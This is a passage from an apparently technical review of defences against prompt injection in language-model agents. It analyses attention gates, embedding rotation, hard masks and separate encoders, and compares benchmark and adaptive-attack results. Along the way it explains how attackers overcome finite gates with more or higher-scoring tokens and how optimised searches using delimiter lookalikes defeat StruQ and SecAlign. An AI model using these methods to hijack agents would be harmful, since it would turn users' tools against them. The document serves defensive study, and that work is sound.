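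They conclude that training does not undo the rotation. This is good evidence that the rotation's effect persists in the models they trained, but it does not show how those models use the difference, since two models can have quite different internal states and still choose the same function call.

### How much a finite gate holds back

Attention gates act directly on the sum, so their effect is easier to calculate. Suppose a position attends to one trusted and one untrusted token with equal scores, which gives each a weight of 0.50. A gate of 0.1 on the untrusted token reduces its weight to

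0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09

The sender can recover the lost weight in two ways. If the untrusted token's score is higher by 2.3, its exponential is about ten times as large, which cancels the gate and restores a weight of 0.50. Ten untrusted tokens with the original score have the same effect, because together they contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1. In general, if there are *N* untrusted tokens for each trusted one, each scores Δ higher and the gate is *g*, the untrusted share is

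g N exp(Δ) / (1 + g N exp(Δ))

The share returns to one half when N exp(Δ) reaches 1/*g*. The bias in Provenance-Aware Transformers works the same way. A penalty of 5 points is equivalent to a gate of about 0.0067, so 148 untrusted tokens, roughly the length of a short email, would offset it against one trusted token if all scores were otherwise equal. A long system prompt would supply more trusted tokens, so it would take more untrusted tokens to offset the penalty.

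If *g* is exactly zero, the untrusted share is zero for any values of *N* and Δ, so no wording or repetition can raise it.

For fixed weights and a limited input length, a very small gate can be nearly as good as zero. Suppose scores never differ by more than 10 and an email has 1,000 tokens for each trusted token. A gate of about one in two billion would then keep the email's share below 1 per cent. But it would also block useful information in the email, such as the date of the team-building event. Training sets the actual gates, and nothing in the design keeps them below a chosen limit.

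Shilov and colleagues tested the trade-off by giving all heads in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same fixed gate on untrusted text. They used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which an agent must use tools to complete a user's task while the tool outputs contain injected instructions. The first column below gives this gate relative to the gate on trusted text, calculated from their settings.

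| Relative gate | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: user tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 11.1% | 60.8% | 24.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.095 | 1.5% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| 0.036 | below 0.4% | 22.6% | below 0.4% | 2.7% |

Some attacks still succeeded in the middle row, where the gate is close to the example's 0.1. The smallest gate stopped nearly all of them, but it left the agent almost unable to complete AgentDyn's tasks. Learned gates balanced security and task completion better because they could differ between heads. One model with learned gates completed 59.6 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with an attack success rate of 1.1 per cent. Shilov and colleagues accept that their tests do not rule out a successful attack by a capable adversary.

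### How data loses its label in generated text

Heads of Security and Provenance-Aware Transformers label generated tokens as the model's own, so text that the assistant copies from Daniel's email is not subject to the restrictions on the original. The first version of ASIDE is an exception because it rotated the reference answer along with the data in its training examples.

Copying removes the label and also restores the data's strength. The gates may have left little information from the email in the state that produced a copied word, but once the model samples that word, the next step receives the word's complete embedding.

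Training cannot forbid copying outright, because a useful summary has to repeat some of the data. The model could still learn not to act on requests it has only reported. But the label no longer shows that the request was Daniel's, so the model would have to infer this from the wording, as an ordinary model does.

Treating all generated text as data has the opposite drawback, because an agent that writes "next, check the calendar" has to act on its own sentence. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, they trained one version that rotated only external text and another that also rotated the assistant's text. With full fine-tuning and no attack, the first completed 9 of AgentDojo's 95 tasks and the second completed 6. Both had largely lost the ability to call tools, so these results are little evidence about how generated text should be labeled.

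A strictly correct rule would mark a generated token as untrusted whenever untrusted text could have influenced it. In ordinary attention, an untrusted email can influence every token generated after it, including the tokens of a function call, so the assistant would have no trusted output after reading its first such email.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, try to formalise these difficulties as a theorem in a June 2026 preprint that lists no journal or conference. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through shared embeddings and shared attention, and whose outputs include what they call control-authoritative decisions: refusing a request, authorising a tool, choosing a policy or writing to memory.

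The property they study is Semantic-Faithful Control. Write *C(s, u)* for the probabilities of the control decisions, given instructions *s* and untrusted text *u*. A model has the property if

u ≡ u′ implies C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

for all *s*, *u* and *u′*, where u ≡ u′ means that the two texts have the same relevant meaning. The decision to use a tool may depend on what an email means, but not on whether the sender wrote it in plain text, in the encoding base64 or with a string of meaningless characters at the end. The condition is weaker than noninterference, which would require equal probabilities for emails with different meanings too.

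The argument begins with recovering a token's source. Suppose an observer sees one internal representation and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If TV is 0.8, even the best observer errs 10 per cent of the time. With shared embeddings, the word "send" has the same vector in both roles, so the error rate for starting embeddings cannot be zero. For states deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap, and they offer measurements from one model in support.

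They next use the split attention sum to show that untrusted text reaches the positions that determine control decisions. Finally, they argue that training can cover only finitely many of the endless possible rewordings and encodings of a request, so a model that behaves correctly on all the versions covered in training may still fail on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude from these steps that no mechanism inside the shared architecture can guarantee perfect Semantic-Faithful Control, and therefore that none can perfectly prevent prompt injection. They do not claim that all defences are useless. They recommend assuming that injections will happen, using several layers of defence and limiting what a successful attack can do.

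### Where the argument falls short

Pant and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee equal treatment of a new rewording, and in the final lines of the proof they conclude that the equation therefore fails for that rewording. This does not follow. Testing a function on ten inputs does not prove that it works on an eleventh, but it does not prove that it fails there either. The function may be correct on every input, and a programmer may be able to prove this from the code. A trained model is also a fixed function, and the theorem does not rule out a proof of equal treatment based on its weights.

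A shared-embedding transformer confirms the gap if its final weights make the probability of each control decision the same for every input. This model meets the theorem's premises because it attends to the email, its embeddings do not reveal a token's source, and its architecture does not enforce equal treatment. Yet it satisfies Semantic-Faithful Control perfectly. The model would be useless as an assistant, but one counterexample is enough to refute the step.

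Pant and colleagues state conditions that would exclude such weights, but they say the main result does not need them. They use these conditions in a separate proposition that almost all small changes to the internal representation alter the model's decisions. "Almost all" refers to a continuous space of possible changes. Actual emails are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so together they make up a set of measure zero in that space. The proposition could therefore hold even if no actual email altered a decision.

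The equation probably fails for most real models, if only because it requires exact equality. If meaningless characters raise the probability of a function call from 1.000 to 1.001 per cent, the model has violated the property, although hardly anyone would call this a successful attack. Pant and colleagues also cite a more serious violation, in which strings found by optimisation make models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. These experiments show that the models tested violate the property, but they do not fix the flaw in the proof.

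Pant and colleagues' own test was less decisive. They tried five attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and both models refused every harmful request. The attacks changed the length and framing of the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that these changes do not violate their definition.

Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeys every instruction in every email, however the sender encodes it, satisfies the property. An assistant can also violate it without any attack, for example if a user asks it to complete the tasks in a TODO file and it can read the file in plain English but not in base64. The theorem would still matter if its proof worked. Noninterference over control decisions implies Semantic-Faithful Control, so if Semantic-Faithful Control were impossible, noninterference would be too.

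A shared transformer architecture does not by itself guarantee that emails leave function calls unchanged. The two-number example proves this narrower claim by giving weights for which an email changes the call, so the proof doesn't need the error formula or the argument about finite training. The example does not show whether a particular set of trained weights leaves calls unchanged.

Pant and colleagues' exemption of ASIDE is harder to defend. They exempt any architecture with a source tag that users cannot write, that attention cannot modify and that survives through all layers, and they cite ASIDE as an early example that provides exactly the separation their result requires. But ASIDE rotates only the starting embeddings, and nothing in its architecture preserves that rotation in later layers. The position that generates the next token attends to the rotated email as it would to any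 other text, so the theorem on control-path exposure applies to ASIDE too.

Even a tag that survived through every layer would not give noninterference, because untrusted content would still enter the computation. In the same section, Pant and colleagues make this point about perfect knowledge of each token's source from its position. Their discussion also does not cover ISE. They reject segment markers because attackers can type them, but that objection does not apply to ISE role numbers, which nobody can type.

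The preprint also exempts separate encoders, hard attention masks and policy engines outside the model, all of which can remove the path from the email to the protected decision. It is again not quite consistent, because its proof of control-path exposure includes the remark that a model would be useless if none of its control-relevant positions attended to untrusted text, yet some of the exempt masks forbid this attention. Both statements can be true only if the positions that decide on function calls are different from the ones that write the summary.

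## What hard attention masks and separate encoders can prove

A design can guarantee that an email cannot affect an output only if it cuts every path between them. A hard mask cuts paths by setting chosen attention weights to exactly zero. Russinovich's exact span veto, published in October 2026, uses such a mask, and he proves what it achieves. The application marks a span of text, such as Daniel's email, and the mask stops every position outside the span from attending to any position inside it, in every layer and head. Tokens in the span still attend to each other and to earlier text, and attention among the other positions works as before.

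The mask adds minus infinity to each blocked score, as the causal mask does. In the earlier three-token example, blocking the first token changes the weights from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to 0, 73 and 27. A sender could use a higher-scoring word to overcome the finite gates of Shilov and colleagues or the finite biases of Zhang and colleagues, but not this mask. The sum that normalises the weights also excludes the blocked token, so that token cannot draw attention away from the instructions.

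### A proof by induction over layers

Suppose the same model runs twice on inputs that differ only inside the span, which contains the text *d* in the first run and a text *d′* with the same number of tokens in the second. Let *S* be the set of positions in the span and *hᵢ(ℓ)* the state at position *i* after layer *ℓ*. The claim is that *hᵢ(ℓ)* is the same in both runs for every position *i* outside *S* and every layer *ℓ*.

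Before the first layer, the state at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Both are the same in the two runs at every position outside the span, so the claim holds for *ℓ* = 0.

Now suppose that it holds after layer *ℓ*. In the next layer, a position *i* outside the span computes its query from its own state, which is the same in both runs. Because of the mask, its update is

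updateᵢ = Σ(j ≤ i, j not in S) aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Every key and value in this sum comes from a position outside the span, where the states are also the same, so the attention weights and the update are the same too. Normalisation and the MLP work on each position separately, so they cannot introduce a difference. The claim therefore holds after layer *ℓ* + 1 and, by induction, after every layer.

The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last position, which lies outside the span, so these probabilities are the same for *d* and *d′*. The sampled token joins the input outside the span, and the same argument applies to the token after it. For the whole output *Y*, this gives

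Pr[Y = y | s, d] = Pr[Y = y | s, d′]

This is full noninterference, because the entire output is protected. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so the equation would hold even if an adversary chose all of them. The span label is therefore binding in the sense defined at the start. The equation also holds whether *d* is an ordinary email, an encoded command or a string that an attacker found by optimisation.

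### What the proof assumes

The two texts must have the same length because a span's length determines the position of everything after it. If Daniel's email grows from 80 tokens to 120, the user's next question moves 40 positions later, and position affects attention scores. A sender could in principle use the length as a signal. Russinovich suggests padding spans to fixed lengths, which removes the signal if only one length is allowed. If several are allowed, the choice among them still conveys a little information.

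The proof also requires that information have no other path out of the span. This holds for a pure transformer, but hybrid models also have recurrent layers, which have no attention weights to mask. For these models, Russinovich computes the recurrent state a second time as though the span's tokens were absent, and uses that version for positions outside the span.

Exactly equal results also require the software to add numbers in the same order every time, because computers round the result of each addition and a different order can change the last digits. Other requests that a server processes at the same moment must not affect that order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B normally sends each token to only a few of its many small expert networks, and its results matched exactly only when Russinovich ran all the experts for every token.

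He checked the veto on ten models with 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters. For each model, one test replaced the span's content and compared all the states outside it bit by bit. Another checked that attention from outside the span to inside was exactly zero. A third confirmed that inputs without a span gave the same results as before. In the fourth, he asked about facts that appeared only inside a span. The ordinary models answered all eight of these questions, and the models with the veto answered none. All ten models passed. The tests check that the software meets the proof's assumptions, but they don't replace the proof.

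A server can break the guarantee by reusing the keys and values it stores to avoid processing the same tokens twice. If it processed the text after Daniel's email while the email was still visible, the stored values for that text may contain information from the email, and a mask applied later cannot remove it. Russinovich therefore advises keeping separate stores for requests with different permissions. He also advises escaping or randomising the marks around a span, so that a sender cannot close the span early and continue in visible text.

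When these conditions are met, Daniel's email cannot cause a function call, but it also cannot contribute to a summary. Russinovich accepts this, describing text under the veto as inert and therefore unusable, and recommends the veto for text the model must not use at all. An assistant at a law firm, for example, could keep one client's documents out of its work for another. He notes that if the application can delete the text before the model receives it, deletion gives the same protection more easily. The veto is useful when the document has to remain complete for human readers, or when different requests may use different parts of it.

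### Contextual Integrity Verification

Contextual Integrity Verification, a design from August 2025, uses a hard mask to enforce an order of trust instead of hiding one span from everything else. For example, the system prompt ranks above the user's request, which ranks above a web page. Each token carries a cryptographically signed label, and the mask requires no change to the model's weights. The demonstrations used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

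The signature lets the software that runs the model detect whether anyone has altered a label since the application issued it. This makes the label harder to forge, but only the mask can enforce it. The design also includes optional gates on the MLP and on the states between layers, but the noninterference proof does not need them in a pure transformer.

Its theorem states that lower-trust tokens cannot influence the states of higher-trust tokens. Let τᵢ be the trust level of the position that reads and τⱼ that of the position it reads from. For the induction to work, the mask must ensure that

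aᵢⱼ = 0 whenever τⱼ < τᵢ

The published mask blocks the opposite case, in which τᵢ < τⱼ. Suppose a web page has trust level 1 and is followed by a user's follow-up question with trust level 2. The theorem requires the mask to stop the question's tokens from attending to the page, but the published mask allows them to, because 2 is not less than 1. It also stops the user's tokens from attending to the system prompt, which has a higher trust level.

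A mask in that direction protects secrecy by keeping high-level text from reaching low-level positions. Preventing prompt injection requires the reverse, keeping low-level text from reaching high-level positions. The mistake may be only in the notation, and the released code could use the correct rule, but the proof does not hold for the mask as printed.

Reversing the inequality repairs the proof, but every ordinary decoder-only transformer already satisfies the repaired theorem when the system prompt comes first, the user's request second and the web page last. In that order, the causal mask stops the first two parts from attending to the page. The trust mask makes a difference only when higher-trust text follows lower-trust text, as the follow-up question does, or when the model generates its answer.

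The implementation also patches only 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. The induction needs the mask in every layer, because a single open layer lets trusted positions take in information from the page. Later masked layers then pass that information between trusted positions, and if the open layer is the last one, the position that produces the next token can attend directly to the page. A proof for 20 layers therefore does not cover the 32-layer model unless something else blocks these paths in the other 12.

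None of the 346 attack prompts in the published tests succeeded. This result doesn't depend on the proof, but it is much weaker than a proof. Even if the prompts had been a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who knows the design would choose prompts to defeat it, and we can't infer from these tests how often those prompts would work.

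On harmless tasks in ten categories, the masked model's output had 93.1 per cent token-level similarity to the original. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the tasks depended on low-trust text. A correct mask should hardly change the output on a task without such text, but a web page summary should change a great deal if the mask hides the page while the model writes the summary. High similarity on summaries would therefore suggest that the model can still read the page as it writes. Russinovich does describe Contextual Integrity Verification as letting the model read untrusted text during generation.

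### The position that writes the answer

Suppose a system prompt describes the assistant's tools, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page follows. These parts have trust levels 3, 2 and 1, and the model uses the corrected mask. The generated tokens also need a trust level, which determines which parts they can attend to.

| Trust level of the answer | What it can read | Result |
|---|---|---|
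| 3 | System prompt | The page cannot affect the answer, but neither can the user's request |
| 2 | System prompt and request | The page cannot affect the answer, so the assistant cannot summarise it |
| 1 | All three parts | The assistant can summarise the page, but the page can affect every word and function call |

Noninterference covers the whole answer with levels 3 and 2, but with level 1 it covers only the states of the system prompt and the request. The page cannot alter those states, but the position that generates the answer combines them with the page's content in one sum, and the learned weights determine how that sum affects the answer. An injected instruction can therefore succeed without altering the system prompt's states.

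Adding an extra token between the page and the answer does not help. If the extra token attends to the page and the answer attends only to the extra token, the page's content can still reach the answer in two steps. If the mask also stops the answer from attending to the extra token, the model again cannot use the page in its answer.

In an ordinary decoder, the same positions produce both the summary and the function calls, but an application could have the model generate the calls at level 2 and the summary at level 1, and treat anything resembling a call in the summary as plain text. The page then cannot affect the calls, by the induction, provided that its length does not change their positions. The model must also determine at level 2 whether to make a call. If it processes the page first and then either continues the summary or starts a call, the page can influence which it does.

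This would work well for "summarise this page and send the summary to my manager". The user's request determines the recipient, and the call can contain a placeholder that the application later replaces with the summary. The approach would not work for tasks whose calls depend on the data, such as the earlier TODO list.

The simplest way to keep the page from affecting the calls is to generate the calls before adding the page to the input. This requires no special mask, and systems whose planners never read the data apply the same method outside the model.

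### How low trust spreads

An agent takes notes, passes the results of one tool to another and reads its own earlier output. With several trust levels, the strict rule for labelling such text is that a result inherits the lowest level of anything its author could read:

t_result = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

*APPA* (2026) applies this minimum whenever information streams combine in one trajectory (one continuous run of an agent). With the levels above, once an agent reads a web page, its text drops from level 2 to level 1 and stays there while the page remains among the inputs. If the agent reads the page at step 3 of 20, the remaining 17 steps are untrusted, including one that only adds two numbers from the user's request.

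*SPA* (2026), which checks the steps of an agent's plan in order, applies the rule to decisions as well as text. Suppose a plan has the assistant send a fixed notice if an email reports that a meeting is cancelled. The developer wrote the notice, so its text is trusted, but whoever sends the email can trigger it. A system could therefore label all its text correctly and still let an outsider choose its actions. To prevent this, SPA gives every step inside a conditional branch or a loop the restrictions of the data that controls it.

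These rules are sound because they assume that a model's output may depend on everything in its input. Costa and colleagues use the same assumption in their planner and acknowledge that it may be too conservative. Even if a model ignored a web page when it wrote a sentence, the rules label the sentence as though it depended on the page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes more precise label propagation through language models as an open problem.

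Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and others that can recover some trust. It identifies the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. If the web page is not among them, the new response can have a higher label, since the model produced it without access to the page. The choice of messages still needs care, because the page's content could affect whether the analysis includes the page.

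*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. These estimates could show whether a sentence was copied from a page or hardly affected by it. However, a small amount of information can be enough for an attack. For example, an attacker may only need the email to determine whether the assistant sends a prepared message, and that yes-or-no decision conveys at most one bit about the email.

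The spread of low trust does not matter much if the assistant only shows the result to a person, because no tool acts on it. But a long-running agent's next function call usually depends on its earlier notes. If those notes are low-trust, the application must block the call, ask the user or make an exception to the rule.

### Separate encoders

Another approach processes instructions and data in separate networks. The forum post *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks* proposes one decoder and two encoders with different weights, one for the trusted prompt and one for the untrusted input. Each encoder turns its text into a sequence of states. The decoder uses these states to generate the answer through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoders.

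Separate encoders guarantee that the email cannot affect the prompt encoder's states before the two streams meet, because the prompt encoder never receives the email. This holds whatever the weights and the order of the texts. The guarantee is especially useful for encoders because they usually let every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. If one such encoder received both the instructions and the email, the email could change the instructions' states in the first layer.

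The decoder then joins the streams. Some of its cross-attention heads read only from the prompt encoder and others only from the input encoder, so the update at a position that writes the answer is

update = Σ(prompt heads) + Σ(input heads)

The decoder adds the outputs of the prompt heads and the input heads to the same state, as an ordinary transformer does with its trusted and untrusted positions. The two groups of heads can learn different functions, and a sender cannot move text from one group to the other. But an adversary who chose the weights could give both groups the same function, and the decoder would then respond to a command in the email as it would to one in the prompt.

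The post relies on training to prevent this. In a typical training example, the prompt would ask for a French translation, and the input would begin with a request to translate it into Russian. The model would be rewarded for translating all of the input, including the request, into French. The post hypothesizes that the prompt heads would learn to obey and the input heads only to process text, but it reports no experiment.

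The post suggests reserving one number in each state for the role if the decoder still confuses the prompt with the input. This number would have one fixed value in the outputs of the prompt heads and another in the outputs of the input heads. In a related proposal for ordinary transformers, the role is an extra number that every layer can read and none can change. Either way, the label would stay readable throughout the model, whereas later layers can overwrite a role vector. The post concedes that a reserved number only makes the label available and cannot ensure that the model never follows instructions in the input. A layer whose weights for that number are zero would be unaffected by it.

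The design treats the model's answer as a third kind of text and trains the model not to follow instructions there either. This addresses commands copied into the answer, though step-by-step reasoning may suffer, according to the post. The design is meant for scanning untrusted text for things like attempted attacks, a narrower use than a general assistant's.

A simpler variant uses a standard encoder–decoder model. The encoder processes the trusted prompt, and the decoder's sequence contains the untrusted input followed by the answer. The prompt's encoded states still don't depend on the input, but the input and the answer now share attention and weights as well as the final state. According to the post, this is less secure than the version with two encoders.

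Separate encoders could give a stronger guarantee if the interface between them were restricted. Pant and colleagues include this restriction in their exemption for separate encoders. If the data encoder could pass only a date within a given year to the rest of the system, it could send at most 366 different values. For fixed instructions, the email could then produce at most 366 distributions of function calls, and a developer could examine each one. The email could supply a false date, but it could not pass on a request to forward the user's messages. Ordinary cross-attention has no such limit, and a summary needs far more information than a date.

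### Guarantees for training data

Separating parameters can also support a proof. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, consider a company that trains a coding assistant on repositories that only some of its employees may read. A single model trained on all the repositories could reveal code to employees who aren't allowed to read it. They divide the training data into security domains, for example one per repository, and train a small module, called an expert, on each. Data from one domain affects only the weights of that domain's expert.

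When an employee submits a query, the system selects a few relevant experts from those the employee may use and combines either their outputs or their parameters. The selection must also avoid the forbidden data, because a selector trained on all the domains could reveal something about a forbidden repository through the experts it chose. One published method compares the query only with summary vectors for the permitted domains.

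Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that agree on every domain the user may access, and let *x* be the query. The required guarantee is

Pr[Y = y | x, D] = Pr[Y = y | x, D′]

for every query and every output. It has the same form as the guarantee for the span veto, and the argument is similar: forbidden data never enters the computation, so changing it cannot change the result. Tiwari and colleagues built the system on the language models GPT-2 and OPT. Compared with models trained only on public data, it improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 38 per cent on a text dataset and by 44 to 62 per cent on code. The added running time was at most 1.9 per cent when the experts ran in parallel.

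Such a proof can easily miss a path from forbidden data to the output, as in a faster method for selecting experts. This method groups similar domains into clusters and searches only the cluster closest to the query. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, so that forbidden ones do not influence which cluster is closest. But the published algorithm forms the clusters beforehand from all the domains, so changing a forbidden repository could move a permitted one into a different cluster, which could change the selected experts and the output. As published, the algorithm appears to violate the definition, although it may leak only a little information this way. The method without clusters does not have this problem.

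The equation has the same query *x* on both sides, and this restriction matters for prompt injection. If Daniel's email were in a training domain that the user may not access, the guarantee would keep it from affecting the answer. But an email assistant retrieves the message and places it in the query, and Tiwari and colleagues leave the control of retrieved text to existing access rules. A user who may read the email passes those rules, so the model receives Daniel's request with the rest of the message.

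## What benchmarks and adaptive attackers show

No proof covers the trained models that use StruQ, ISE, ASIDE or learned attention weights, so the evidence for these designs comes from tests. A fixed benchmark replays prewritten attacks and measures the success rate of those attacks only. In an adaptive test, an attacker develops new attacks against the particular defence. The defence has failed if they work, but otherwise the test shows only that this attacker failed with this budget.

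Benchmarks and adaptive attackers can give very different results for the same model. Shilov and colleagues ran 100 attacks from the benchmark InjecAgent on GPT-OSS-20B without any added defence, and none succeeded. They then trained other language models to write injections, and the best of these attackers succeeded on 97 per cent of the same 100 goals.

### Measuring separation with a probe

SEP, the measure from the 2024 paper by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, tests separation without an attacker. It uses a probe, a short unrelated task with a known answer that would otherwise be unlikely to appear in the output. Suppose the instructions ask for a summary of Daniel's email and the probe is "Name the day after Monday". In one run the probe is in the instructions, and the model should write "Tuesday". In the other run the probe is in the email, and the model may mention the question but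 should not answer it.

The score compares the two runs over many such pairs:

SEP = (probes answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (probes answered in the instructions)

If a model answers 600 of 1,000 probes when they appear in the instructions, and also answers 180 of those 600 when they appear in the data, it answers 420 only in the instructions. Its SEP score is 420 / 600, or 70 per cent. Its SEP utility, the share of all probes that it answers in the instructions, is 60 per cent. The full dataset has 9,160 pairs.

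A high SEP score means little if the utility is low, because the formula leaves out every pair in which the model ignored the probe in the instructions. A model that rarely answers probes anywhere can still score well. The probes are also fixed and harmless, so SEP measures how a model treats requests like Daniel's but not how well it withstands a determined attacker.

### The same training with three kinds of embedding

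Zverev and colleagues used six pretrained models to compare ASIDE with ISE and with a version that had only special delimiter tokens and an explanatory prompt. They trained every version for three epochs on the same harmless instruction-following examples and chose the training settings for each by the same rule. Differences in the results therefore reflect the embeddings rather than training against attacks.

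ASIDE raised the SEP score on every model. The smallest gain over delimiters was 12.3 percentage points, on Llama 2 7B, where the score rose from 68.7 to 81.0 per cent. On Qwen3 8B it rose from 45.3 to 71.4 per cent. The largest gain, 44.1 points on Mistral 7B, is less impressive because SEP utility on that model fell from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent, so ASIDE's score there is based on only about a quarter of the probes. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a brittle utility measure, since the same model did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges answer quality.

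They also ran fixed attacks. BIPIA-text hides instructions in emails, web pages, tables and documents to summarise. In the StruQ benchmark, each of 208 ordinary tasks contains an injected instruction to print a particular word. Its out-of-distribution version places the injection both before and after the data. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Base model | BIPIA-text: delimiters | BIPIA-text: ISE | BIPIA-text: ASIDE | StruQ out-of-distribution: delimiters | StruQ out-of-distribution: ISE | StruQ out-of-distribution: ASIDE |
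|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 4.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 | 16.3 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 55.8 | 10.8 |
| Average | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

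On BIPIA-text, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate by two thirds, and every model improved. On the StruQ test, the average fell only from 45 to 36 per cent, and nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models changed by a few points at most, and Llama 2 7B got worse. The size of the improvement on Qwen3 8B is also uncertain, because its rate with delimiters had a standard deviation of 17 points over the three runs.

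When the injection came only at the end of the data, ASIDE reduced the StruQ average from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. Its advantage came mainly from completion attacks, and on the three simpler kinds it did about as well as the other versions. In four other benchmarks, users directly tried to talk the model out of its instructions. ASIDE lowered their success rate by about 9 points on two benchmarks and by 2.7 points on a third, and made no difference on the fourth.

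Rotation thus makes a model less likely to follow requests embedded in data, even without training to resist attacks. But an attack that succeeds one time in three is still a serious problem for an email assistant.

In this comparison, ISE's SEP score on Llama 2 7B (68.5 per cent) was almost the same as the score for delimiters, but on Qwen3 8B it was about 11 points lower. Zverev and colleagues describe a slight improvement over delimiters on the out-of-distribution StruQ test, but their published attack success rates average 51 per cent for ISE and 45 per cent for delimiters. Most of that difference comes from Mistral 7B.

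Wu and colleagues had reported much better results for ISE. In their tests, it raised average robust accuracy, the share of attacks that a model withstands, by up to 15.75 per cent on StruQ's attacks and by up to 18.68 per cent on an instruction hierarchy benchmark. The two papers used different training data and baselines, and some of Wu and colleagues' models had seen malicious instructions in training. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but neither paper isolates the cause. In both papers, ISE slightly improved the quality of ordinary answers on AlpacaEval.

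### Varied injections and well-placed labels

A defence can look better than it is if the test always uses the same injection. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the evidence for StruQ and SecAlign in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. SecAlign is a successor to StruQ that uses DPO to teach a model to prefer answers that ignore the injection. The earlier tests relied mainly on one injected request, to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues report that in those tests hand-written attacks almost never succeeded, while attacks optimised by computer succeeded 4 per cent of the time against StruQ and never against SecAlign.

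Jia and colleagues tested the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct versions of both defences on two benchmarks that paired user tasks with injected tasks. One had 4,900 combinations drawn from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. The other had 1,000 combinations of multiple-choice questions. They scored each output by how well it completed the injected task, with a maximum score of 1.

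A hand-written attack that combined several known tricks scored 0.03 and 0.10 against StruQ on the two benchmarks, and 0.06 and 0.14 against SecAlign. Without a defence it scored 0.52 and 0.46, so both defences still stopped most hand-written attacks. Some of the remaining successes may be accidental, because a model that answers the user's multiple-choice question wrongly may happen to pick the letter that answers the injected one.

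Provenance-Aware Transformers, by Zhang and colleagues, reports even lower attack success rates on fixed tests. These used held-out examples from the paper's own SEP-based dataset and three datasets with different tasks and injection styles. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attacks succeeded in 17 to 33 per cent of cases without a defence and in at most 0.7 per cent with the full design. The same training without the ring components achieved much of this reduction, lowering the rate to 0.8 per cent on the held-out examples and 0.3 to 8.6 per cent on the other datasets.

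The ring components made the most difference on unfamiliar attacks. For Mistral 7B, the success rate on the largest unfamiliar dataset was 17.8 per cent with training alone and 0.03 per cent with the components. The results on the smallest dataset are weaker evidence. Its published rates are all multiples of 1/58, which suggests it contains only 58 attacks, and zero successes in 58 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

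In the held-out SEP examples, only the injected instruction was labelled ring 3, so a model could pass the test by ignoring everything with that label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content just as it suppresses injections, and their attack tests do not measure how well the model can still summarise an email labelled ring 3.

To find out which component protected the models, the researchers set the attention bias to zero after training and left the role embeddings in place. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attack success rose to between 68 and 90 per cent, well above the rates for the undefended model. The role embeddings by themselves gave these models almost no protection. Embeddings could still be capable of helping, because these models had learned to resist injections with the bias on and had little need to use the embeddings for that.

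### Attackers who adapt

White-box attackers know a model's weights and can use them to search for text that triggers a chosen output. Jia and colleagues ran GCG, a standard search of this kind. It scored 0.80 on the language tasks and 0.88 on the multiple-choice questions against StruQ, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. When they adapted the search to exploit lookalikes of the reserved delimiters, the scores rose to 1.00 on both benchmarks against StruQ, and to 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign.

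These searches take a lot of compute, so the samples were small, with 50 combinations for the language tasks and 25 for the multiple-choice questions. With 18 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 86 per cent. Even the low end is far above the rates from the earlier tests. StruQ's filter removes exact copies of its delimiters as designed, but that did not stop an attacker who could search for other text with the same effect.

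Zhang and colleagues also used GCG and a second white-box method called NeuExe, and ran each for 2,000 optimisation steps. They tested only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | GCG | NeuExe |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.7% | 48.4% |
| Same training, no ring components | 3.2% | 19.7% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Jia and colleagues attacked the undefended model in the first row with GCG, and their attack scored 1.00. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Zhang and colleagues searched for one text that would work across many examples, which is harder than finding a separate text for each, and their attacker was probably weaker. Their attack failed half the time even without a defence, so it is a mild test of a good defence.

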